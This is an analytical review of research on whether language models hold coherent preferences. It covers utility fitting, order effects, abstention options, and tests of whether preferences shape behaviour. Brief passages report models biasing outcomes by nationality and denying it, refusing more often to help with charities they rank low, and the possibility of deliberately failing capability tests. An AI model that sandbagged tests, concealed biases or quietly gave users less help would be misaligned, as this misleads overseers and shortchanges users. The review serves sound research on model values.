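The study uses 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The researchers present two outcomes at a time as options A and B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell the model to reply with only the letter. Models often favour one letter, so the researchers ask about each pair ten times in each order and count how many of the twenty answers choose each outcome. These are stated preferences, because the model only reports which outcome it prefers.

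Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, or 7 per cent, and chose the pairs as they went along:

1. They start with random pairs, in which every outcome appears twice.
2. They fit utilities to the answers.
3. Among the pairs they haven't asked about, they look for those whose utilities seem close and whose outcomes have come up in few questions so far.
4. They ask about up to 500 of these pairs, fit the utilities again and repeat.

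Close calls are the most informative. Nobody learns much by asking whether a model prefers less poverty to an asteroid.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome o has a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). To answer a question, the model is supposed to draw one value from each outcome's curve and pick the outcome with the higher value. The probability that it picks x over y is then

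P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the two draws has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should pick x in 73 answers out of 100. If both variances were 2, it should pick x in only 62. A nearly even split can therefore come from close means or large variances. A computer adjusts the mean and variance of every outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

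### How well the utilities fit

To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues used randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of it. They also fitted utilities to a fake model that answers at random. Here is how OpenAI's GPT-4o compares with it:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers on the majority side of a pair | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Left-out pairs where the utilities predict the majority answer | 92.0% | 50.3% |
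| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

(Random answers score above 50 per cent on the top row because twenty coin tosses rarely split ten to ten.)

The paper reports the frequency of cycles as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. Its text puts the frequency below 1 per cent for the largest models, which is lower than its figure for GPT-4o implies, but cycles are rare by either figure.

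All three measures improve as models score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that the paper's graphs use as the measure of "scale". The correlation between that score and the accuracy of the utilities is 0.76. This may be because more capable models have more coherent values, or because they understand the questions better or stay in one character more consistently across answers.

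The 92 per cent accuracy is still impressive, because the Thurstonian fit assumes that one bell curve per outcome explains every choice, and its predictions about new pairs could have been wrong. If the left-out pairs are typical, the fit gets about 9,000 of the 115,785 unasked pairs wrong. This accuracy is good evidence for values in the predictive sense, at least as long as the questions keep the same form. But it depends only on which outcome gets more answers, so a slight lean counts as much as a unanimous preference.

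### Lotteries, means and open questions

The researchers also asked the models to compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery directly. In more capable models, this utility was closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The same was true, though less strongly, when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with the winner of a future election.

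Researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. In one of the twenty scenarios, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard for it and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. He burns out and leaves if he isn't promoted. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The utilities of more capable models fit a pattern of this kind more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely. So the models' answers seem to reflect information about causes and effects. But the test only measures whether the utility of a step matches that of its likely results, and a model could produce that match by judging that hard work sounds better than slacking.

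Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models with linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. They recorded the activations while a model read a single outcome, and trained probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. The probes predicted the choices of the smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B, barely better than chance, but they predicted those of Llama-3.3-70B nearly as accurately as the fitted utilities did.

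This is some evidence for values in the sense of a guiding state, because the information is there before the model has anything to compare. But a probe only reads activations, and a network can contain information that it doesn't use in its choices. Researchers could test whether the model uses this information by changing the activations and checking whether the choices change to match. The probe might also be picking up how pleasant a sentence sounds, which would predict many of the same answers.

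The models also answered open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. The researchers compared each reply with utilities they had fitted to the possible answers. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 37 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility maximisation. The result shows that the utilities are not just a product of the A-or-B format. But the choices were hypothetical, so the test compares two ways of asking for a preference. It does not show whether the utilities predict what a model does when it acts.

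### Ten lives for one

The paper's most striking result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers got this figure by fitting utilities to outcomes that differ in the number of people and their country, and then drawing a curve through the utilities for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of lives, and a_X and b_X are constants. To find the exchange rate, one looks for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same height. If both countries have the same a, then N lives from X are worth as much as M lives from Y when

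N / M = exp( (b_Y − b_X) / a ).

The exponential makes the ratio very sensitive. Suppose a is 0.5. A difference of 1.15 between the two values of b gives a ratio of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one. The order of the countries could be quite secure while the number ten is not. (The researchers left out cases where the curve fitted poorly.)

The paper notes that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues regard the exchange rates as implicit values that such denials hide. But the denial and the answers behind the exchange rate are both responses to questions, and the fit can't show which better reflects what guides the model.

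The answers may also depend on the model's beliefs. Each outcome is a piece of news, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that its utility depends on what the model already takes for granted. A model that believes cancer already has a cure will assign little utility to news of one. News that doctors saved someone from an illness implies that the person was ill, which may be more surprising in one country than in another.

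### Where the gaps go

The paper mentions preferential gaps, but its method cannot record one. The model has to reply with A or B. The fit then gives every outcome a mean, and comparing the means ranks every pair. Even the fake model that answers at random gets a complete and transitive ordering. In an optional last step, the researchers can take high-confidence predictions from the fit for pairs that nobody has asked about, add them to the data as if the model had given those answers, and fit everything again.

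Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by the average share of answers on the majority side, which they describe as a proxy. This share tracks how decisive an agent is, so it can mislead about completeness in both directions. An agent that is indifferent between many outcomes has complete preferences, but it will often split its answers and get a low score. The software agent that picks alphabetically whenever it has no preference would get a perfect score, because it always takes the audit over the bug fix, whichever comes first in the question.

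### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers A whichever option is listed first. If the sum is $10,000, it chooses the money in both orders, and if the sum is $1,000, it chooses the car in both orders. On pairs where it has no clear favourite, GPT-4o tends to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B. Averaging the two orders counts these answers as an even split, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model has learned to use a fixed letter to express indifference.

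The researchers found that, across many models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders of the two outcomes predicted left-out answers much better than utilities fitted without averaging. This is a good reason to average. If they had asked in only one order, they would have recorded a unanimous preference for whichever outcome came first, and these false preferences would have distorted the fit.

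But averaging would help just as much if the model had a gap between $3,000 and the car, because an even split is a better record of a gap than a unanimous preference is. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap. The change from $3,000 to $10,000 doesn't show this either, because more than tripling the money could make the model prefer it in both cases. The small-improvement test would offer, say, $3,100. If the model still answers A both times, and always prefers $3,100 to $3,000, it may have a gap, or it may be failing to notice a small difference.

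A Thurstonian fit could hide even this result by giving the car a very wide curve. Suppose $3,000 has a mean of 1.0 and $3,100 has a mean of 1.4, each with a variance of 0.01, while the car has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 4. The fit then predicts that the model will nearly always choose $3,100 over $3,000, but will choose the car over either sum about half the time. Someone reading the results would conclude that the model has a complete ordering and chooses inconsistently when the car is an option.

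The trick fails with two versions of the car. Suppose the model always prefers a car with a full tank to one with an empty tank, but splits its answers evenly when comparing either car with either sum. As with the two audits and two bug fixes earlier, no scores can match both the firm preferences and the even splits, however wide the curves are. Many such cases could exist even with an average accuracy of 92 per cent. Researchers could look for them by adding slightly improved versions of outcomes to the list.

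### A utility index in every one-letter answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a kind of utility is present whenever a language model answers with a single letter. Before it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, a model computes a score called a logit for every token it knows. It then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ),

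where u_i is the token's logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This is the same formula that researchers use to infer what a noisy agent wants, with logits in place of expected utilities. The lower the temperature, the more reliably the model picks the token with the highest logit.

Economists have used this formula since the 1970s. In Daniel McFadden's logit model, a person picks the option with the highest value of u_i + τε_i, where u_i is the option's utility and ε_i is random noise. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the chance that it falls below a number e is exp(−exp(−e)). To see that this gives the same probabilities:

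1. Option i wins if ε_j is less than ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ for every other option j.
2. The noise terms are independent, so for a given ε_i we can multiply the chances of these events.
3. Averaging the product over all values of ε_i gives 1/K, where K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/τ) over all options, including i itself.
4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u_i/τ) gives the formula for P(i).

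So the logits play exactly the role of utilities in McFadden's model, and for models with public weights, researchers can read them directly instead of estimating them from choices. (The Thurstonian model works the same way, with bell-curve noise in place of Gumbel noise.)

The proof holds for any logits, so even an untrained network with random weights has a utility index in this sense, much as any behaviour maximises some utility function. Within one question, the index always ranks the options completely and transitively. But the index is assigned to the letters A and B in that question. It describes a preference between outcomes only if the same outcome keeps its place when the letters, the order or the other options change, so Buchanan and Foster test whether it does.

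### Which parts of the index are stable?

Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. Every model passed the easiest test, favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Cycles were rare. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. This held 86 per cent of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest rate, and 100 per cent of the time for four models.

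The models did much worse when both options were the same portfolio. Ideally they would pick each letter half the time, but GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others almost always picked the same letter. This supports part of what Mazeika and colleagues say about order effects. There can't be a gap between a portfolio and itself, so here a fixed letter goes with indifference. But a model might fall back on the same habit when it can't compare two options, so a fixed letter may not always mean indifference.

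The index was also unstable when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. In McFadden's model, this shouldn't affect the odds between the original two. They score each case as 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change, so a score of 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 0.12. A score of 0.3 means the odds change by a factor of nearly six. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' orderings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't.

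This kind of instability matters for the exchange rates between lives, which depend on the distances between utilities and not just on their order. Mazeika and colleagues offered only two options at a time, so it couldn't show up in their data.

In this study, "completeness" has yet another meaning, the probability that the model answers with one of the letters offered. Llama 3.1 70B scores only 0.76 because about a quarter of its probability goes to other tokens. The score measures how well a model follows the answer format, so a model could score 1 and still lack preferences about most of the portfolios.

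Buchanan and Foster also fit a specific utility function to the choices. With return μ and standard deviation σ in per cent, a portfolio is worth

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimates run from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a riskier one with 8 and 25. The riskier one is better if β is below 0.0053, so Qwen should choose it and Ministral should choose the safe one.

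To check that the method can find a utility function when there is one, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to choose as if β were 0.0001 and the other as if it were 0.0045. From choices outside the training data, they estimated β at 0.000087 for the first copy and 0.00456 for the second. Training also removed nearly all of the copies' bias towards one letter.

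## Does the ordering survive a change in how the model is asked?

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' A-or-B answers, and these utilities predicted answers to new questions of the same form very well. But if an ordering reflects what a model values, it should also hold when the form of the question changes. Other researchers have since let models decline to choose, made one option steadily better, and looked separately at answers that earlier studies averaged. The orderings often change and sometimes disappear, although in two studies from 2026 they stayed largely the same when models could abstain.

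### "No preference" between lives

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested the claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. They used the same eleven countries, asked about every pair in both orders, and repeated each question three times. One version used a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country's lives, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

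On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all eleven countries got the same score.

Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such preferences in response to the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues, who think such denials hide implicit values, could reply that forcing a choice reveals those values. The experiment doesn't show which of them is right. It also doesn't test the ten-to-one exchange rate, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting curves to different numbers of lives, and they tried only one model.

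A model that answers "no preference" could value the options equally or have no ranking between them. Researchers could run the small-improvement test by offering eleven lives in one country against ten in another, but a model that still answered "no preference" might just be refusing to rank lives at all.

Other details of the format matter. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys and varied the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or with text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

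### Abstaining on one side or both

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They got a stated ranking by asking each model which of two values mattered more, and a revealed ranking by giving it 3,000 detailed dilemmas and recording which values its chosen actions served. In some versions the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

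When models were allowed to give these neutral answers to questions about the values themselves, they did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral nearly every time. The researchers then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

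| Stated values | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May abstain | Forced choice | Higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May abstain | May abstain | Near zero or negative for many models |

These numbers depend heavily on Mahajan and colleagues dropping every neutral answer before ranking the values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model abstains on half of them, its stated ranking rests on the 60 pairs where it picked a value. Forcing it to answer the other 60 seems to have added mostly noise, since the ranking matched its choices in the dilemmas better without those answers. This is decent evidence that the model has a partial ordering that forced choice obscures.

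The researchers ranked the 16 values by the share of decisive comparisons each one won. The resulting ranking isn't evidence that the model has a complete ordering. If truthfulness won nine of its ten decisive comparisons and creativity won its only one, creativity would rank higher even if the model had abstained when comparing the two.

Dropping neutral answers can leave too few dilemmas to rank a model's values reliably. If a model is neutral in 98 per cent of the dilemmas, only 60 remain for ranking 16 values, and the researchers excluded only models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time. A match near zero may just mean that the model made too few choices to produce a stable ranking, so it doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

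Keeping the neutral answers as ties wouldn't solve this, because so many values would be tied that the ranking would contain little information. An observer could instead record a partial ordering and treat "Equal Preference" and "Depends" differently. "Equal Preference" is at least a claim of indifference. "Depends" could indicate a gap in the ordering, but when the question is about truthfulness and privacy in general, it could also mean that the answer depends on details the question leaves out. That explanation is less convincing when the prompt describes a detailed dilemma.

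### Can we take a neutral answer at face value?

A model can correctly report that the user it is playing has no preference and still choose systematically. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, had models play users with specified preferences. One such user likes risk and has no particular taste in colours, and the model chooses either a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case for them.

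Someone with no colour preference needn't pick each case half the time, but how often they pick each one shouldn't change when the researchers alter only the user's attitude to risk. Across five models, this frequency changed by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76 per cent of 477 scenarios like this one. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference on the unrelated matter, such as colour, changes that large occurred in at most 3.6 per cent of scenarios.

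So a forced choice can have a consistent direction even when the person it is supposed to represent has no preference. This weakens the inference from GPT-4o's leanings on the four-point scale to a hidden ranking of lives. It also weakens the inference from "No preference" to even-handed behaviour, since the models in this experiment reported neutrality accurately and then leaned anyway. (The analogy is imperfect, because Ren and colleagues studied simulated users and not the models' own preferences.)

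An option to abstain can introduce its own bias. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of someone's comparisons and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. A question had a definite answer only if a chain of comparisons connected the two items. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify questions without a definite answer, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option even for questions that had one. A researcher who added a similar option to questions about values might therefore count more gaps in the model's preferences than there are, and would have no correct answer to check against.

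### Making one outcome steadily better

Another way to test an ordering is to change the outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one feature at a time. For example, a recession might range from very deep to very mild. They called each series of seven outcomes a ladder.

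The researchers compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order. If a model prefers a mild recession to a deep one, the mild one should do at least as well against any third outcome. So a ladder passes against a given outcome if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. Each model took 3,000 of these tests. Here are the pass rates for the models that the researchers ran both with and without reasoning:

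| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60 per cent of its tests without reasoning. This doesn't fit well with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more coherent. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

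The test is strict because a ladder has seven rungs and fails if the model loses even one more answer in twenty at any rung than at the one below. The average pass rate across all 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. If drops occurred independently, that would mean a drop at only about one in twelve of the steps between rungs. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, it would be about one in five. A curve that never changes direction also accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates on average. So most models respond to the feature that changes, but not reliably enough to keep all seven rungs in order.

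In another respect the test is too easy, because a flat curve passes. If the other outcome is terrible, the model may choose every step of the ladder over it every time, which produces a flat curve and no evidence of how the model ranks the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically clear trend, the lowest share of any model.

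When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Their choices were less consistent when they compared those steps with something else. Ajayi and colleagues call this incoherence, but preferential gaps could produce the same pattern. The software agent always prefers an audit with a report to one without, but it may have no preference between either audit and a bug fix. If it has to choose, its picks may depend on incidental changes in wording, which would make the win rate go up and down. The models in this experiment couldn't abstain, so we can't tell from their answers whether they had preferential gaps or contradictory preferences.

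### An ordering made by averaging

Researchers often average a model's answers over different wordings and presentation orders to remove the effects of both. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averaging can also create an ordering where there was none.

They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. Seven principles make 21 pairs. With six groups of descriptions and two presentation orders, each model produced twelve sets of choices, which makes 60 in total. The researchers turned reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They then checked each set in three ways:

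- **One ordering.** Is there a ranking such that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked principle at least half the time? This was true of 36 sets.
- **One firm ordering.** Does the model follow such a ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair? This was true of 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- **A mixture of orderings.** Could the model be drawing one of several rankings at random for each answer? This was possible for 13 sets.

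Thirty-six of the 60 sets of choices formed an ordering, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24 per cent of the roughly two million ways to settle 21 pairs do so. But the orderings were fragile. In 26 of the 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which description came first, the ranking changed or the choices broke the ordering in a different way. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of all, then as second from last when the descriptions were swapped.

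Next, Wasson and colleagues averaged the twelve sets for each model. Four of the five models now fitted one ordering, and also a mixture of orderings. All four treated violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, which looks like a shared moral hierarchy. Yet for three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. (The agreement at the top and bottom may also owe something to the examples, since people had rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the disloyal acts in every group.)

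To see how averaging can do this, suppose we ask the software agent to compare three tasks, first listing each pair in alphabetical order and then in reverse:

| | Audit over bug fix | Bug fix over copy-editing | Audit over copy-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Reverse | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

When the options are listed alphabetically, the agent usually picks the audit over the bug fix, the bug fix over the copy-editing, and the copy-editing over the audit, which is a cycle. When they are listed in reverse, the cycle runs the other way. But the averages across the two listings put the audit first, the bug fix second and the copy-editing last.

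A mixture of orderings doesn't explain the individual rows either. Suppose the agent drew a ranking at random for each answer in the alphabetical row. The audit would rank above the bug fix in 90 per cent of the draws, and the bug fix above the copy-editing in 70 per cent. Both would hold in at least 60 per cent of the draws, so the audit would rank above the copy-editing at least that often. But the agent picks the audit over the copy-editing only 40 per cent of the time. The reverse row is inconsistent with a mixture for a similar reason, though the averages are consistent with one.

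Averaging the two orders is still sometimes right. Suppose a model would pick the audit 60 per cent of the time if order had no effect, but its habit of favouring the first option shifts that by 30 points. It will pick the audit 90 per cent of the time when the audit is listed first and 30 per cent when it is listed second, and the average recovers the 60. An observer can look for such a habit in the separate rows, because it should move every pair in the same direction. But in the table, reversing the list lowers the first two percentages and raises the third.

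Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle, just as majority voting can on a company board. Suppose an agent follows three rankings equally often: audit, bug fix, copy-editing; bug fix, copy-editing, audit; and copy-editing, audit, bug fix. Two-thirds of the time, it will choose the audit over the bug fix, and it will choose the bug fix over copy-editing and copy-editing over the audit just as often.

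Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think this explains much of the apparent inconsistency in language models. They asked seven models about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model had a single ordering and the same kind of noise for every option, and it usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. Fitting several orderings to a model's answers often predicted new answers better than fitting one, and the effective number of orderings ranged from one to almost five.

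A gap would break the same rule. Suppose the software agent always prefers the audit with a report to the one without, but splits its choices evenly when comparing either audit with a bug fix. Under the rule, it should always prefer the audit with a report to the bug fix. A single ordering can also break the rule if some options are noisier than others, which Mazeika and colleagues' method allows. The models also broke it when they compared city populations, which conflicting values are unlikely to explain. So Chawla and colleagues have good evidence against one ordering with uniform noise, but weaker evidence that each model has several sets of values.

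Chawla and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that a mixture failed to fit 47 of 60 sets. But Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to fit a mixture almost exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for random answers and asked which description predicted best.

### Orderings that survived an option to abstain

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models contradictory facts about fictional people, places and organisations. They attributed each fact to a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media account, and measured how far naming the sources shifted each model's answer. Every model ranked the four kinds of source consistently, and most of them trusted the agencies and newspapers more than the individuals and social media accounts.

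They then added "Can't be answered" as an option. All 13 rankings remained transitive, and 11 models produced the same hierarchy as under forced choice. Nine of the models gave the new option an average probability of about 12 per cent or less when they could see the sources, and the other four gave it between 40 and 56 per cent.

This is good evidence that forced choice doesn't always create the ordering. But a ranking of four sources is much easier to keep consistent than one of seven principles, since 24 of the 64 possible sets of choices across its six pairs are transitive. Schuster and colleagues also averaged over thousands of conflicts, so their result doesn't show that individual sets of choices were transitive. Another change in presentation did reverse a preference. When they showed the social media account's information twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's.

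Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found that social biases persisted similarly. They asked ten models to choose between two groups, or between a stereotype and its opposite, without enough information to justify either answer. They then added "Prefer not to answer" as an option and measured how lopsided the remaining answers were.

On StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, the models abstained less than 20 per cent of the time, and the gap between the shares of answers on each side changed by less than six percentage points for every model. On BBQ, which asks about short stories that don't contain the answer, the models abstained 80 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the gap shrank for nine of the ten. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 26 to about 14 points. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared only two sides at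 a time, so a leaning could persist in their data even if the full ordering did not.

### Why do the results differ?

How often the models abstain explains part of the difference. If a model rarely chooses the neutral option, most of its answers stay the same, and so does its ordering. If it always chooses that option, as GPT-4o did with lives, its answers give no ordering. The four models that often answered "Can't be answered" but kept their rankings are more informative than models that abstain almost never or always.

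The subject of the question may matter too. Equal value is an obvious answer to a question about human lives, and developers have good reason to train models to give it, but less reason to train them to be neutral between a newspaper and a government agency. Missing information alone doesn't make models abstain, though, since most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested chose between contradictory claims they had no way to check.

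The neutral options also mean different things. "No preference" means there is none, while someone with a very firm preference could choose "Prefer not to answer". "Can't be answered" is a judgment about the evidence, and "Depends" may be a request for more detail.

Finally, Khan and colleagues scored neutral answers as halfway between the two options, while Mahajan and colleagues left them out. Suppose a model is neutral in 98 out of 100 answers and picks the audit over the bug fix in the other two. Counting neutral answers as half gives the audit 51 per cent, which is almost a tie, while leaving them out gives it 100 per cent, which looks like a firm preference.

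## Does the ordering predict what the model does elsewhere?

A language model's answers could form a stable ordering without influencing anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities accurately predicted answers left out of the fitting, but those answers came from the same questionnaire. A consistent way of answering questionnaires would explain that accuracy as well as a state that guides the model's actions would. Only the guiding state should also affect other behaviour, such as how hard the model works or what it advises people to do.

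Much of the worry about misaligned AI depends on a model's preferences carrying over into its behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that a model can't strategically pursue a bad goal, for example by deliberately failing a test of its abilities, unless its preferences influence what it does.

A transfer test also needs an assumption about where a preference would show. A nurse may like one patient much more than another and still treat both equally well. Someone who measured only the quality of her care would wrongly conclude that she had no favourite.

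### Writing essays to save lives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either political policies or numbers of lives saved, which varied by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

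Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of texts whose prompts differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ordering for one text and the bottom third for the other. Three other language models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, judged which text was better.

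The researchers ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| Text | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-ranked outcome | Written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after a plea for maximum effort | Written without the plea | 76.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" writer | Written as a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome on offer | 40.5% |

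The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. The high-ranked outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort had a reliable advantage in 25 of them. The plea also lengthened the incident reports by about 66 words on average, compared with less than two words for the high-ranked outcome.

### What the null result excludes

The judges noticed the effects of the other changes, so insensitive judging can't explain the result. The models could also have written better essays, because the plea for effort improved on the baseline prompt while the high-ranked outcomes did not. Letting the models reason before they wrote didn't change the result.

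A small effect remains possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. But the judges declared a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons, so even at 53.6 per cent, the high-ranked outcome would win only about three more of every hundred comparisons than it lost. The win rate was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of pairs with the widest utility gaps, but it didn't rise steadily as the gaps grew, so this may well be chance.

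Perhaps the models didn't believe the offer, since a sponsor is unlikely to save 1,000 people from a terminal illness because an incident report is well written. But the harmful offers were no more credible, and they still lowered quality. Disbelief could explain both results only if models react to harmful content even when they don't believe the offer. That is quite possible, since Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

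The models may also have values about conduct that don't work as incentives. In three of the four groups of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones were good, such as saving a single jellyfish. A model that works properly for any decent cause, and holds back only when success would do harm, would produce much the same results. The fourth group, policies, doesn't fit this explanation well. The models ranked some policies very low, such as a nationwide abortion ban, yet wider utility gaps still didn't reliably improve the writing.

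The models may have been doing their best even before the plea for effort. A conscientious model could treat the plea as information about what the user wants, and so write something longer and more elaborate. It would then be following its values about conduct both with and without the plea.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods don't find "desires" that motivate language models the way similar preferences might motivate animals. They also conclude that preferences that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports the claim about motivation, at least for these models and tasks. It gives weaker support to the claim about safety, because a preference can do harm without making a model try harder, for example by biasing its advice.

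### Advice, refusals and reading comprehension

Slama and colleagues looked for such effects in five unnamed models. They asked each model to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and built a ranking from the answers. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should support. The ranking from this advice had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 with the first ranking. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

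This test is close to the original questions, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" invite much the same answer. The researchers also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions.

The refusals are better evidence, because refusing is a different behaviour from ranking. The models often declined to compare two recipients, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Someone asking for advice about a charity the model ranks low might therefore get less help without knowing why.

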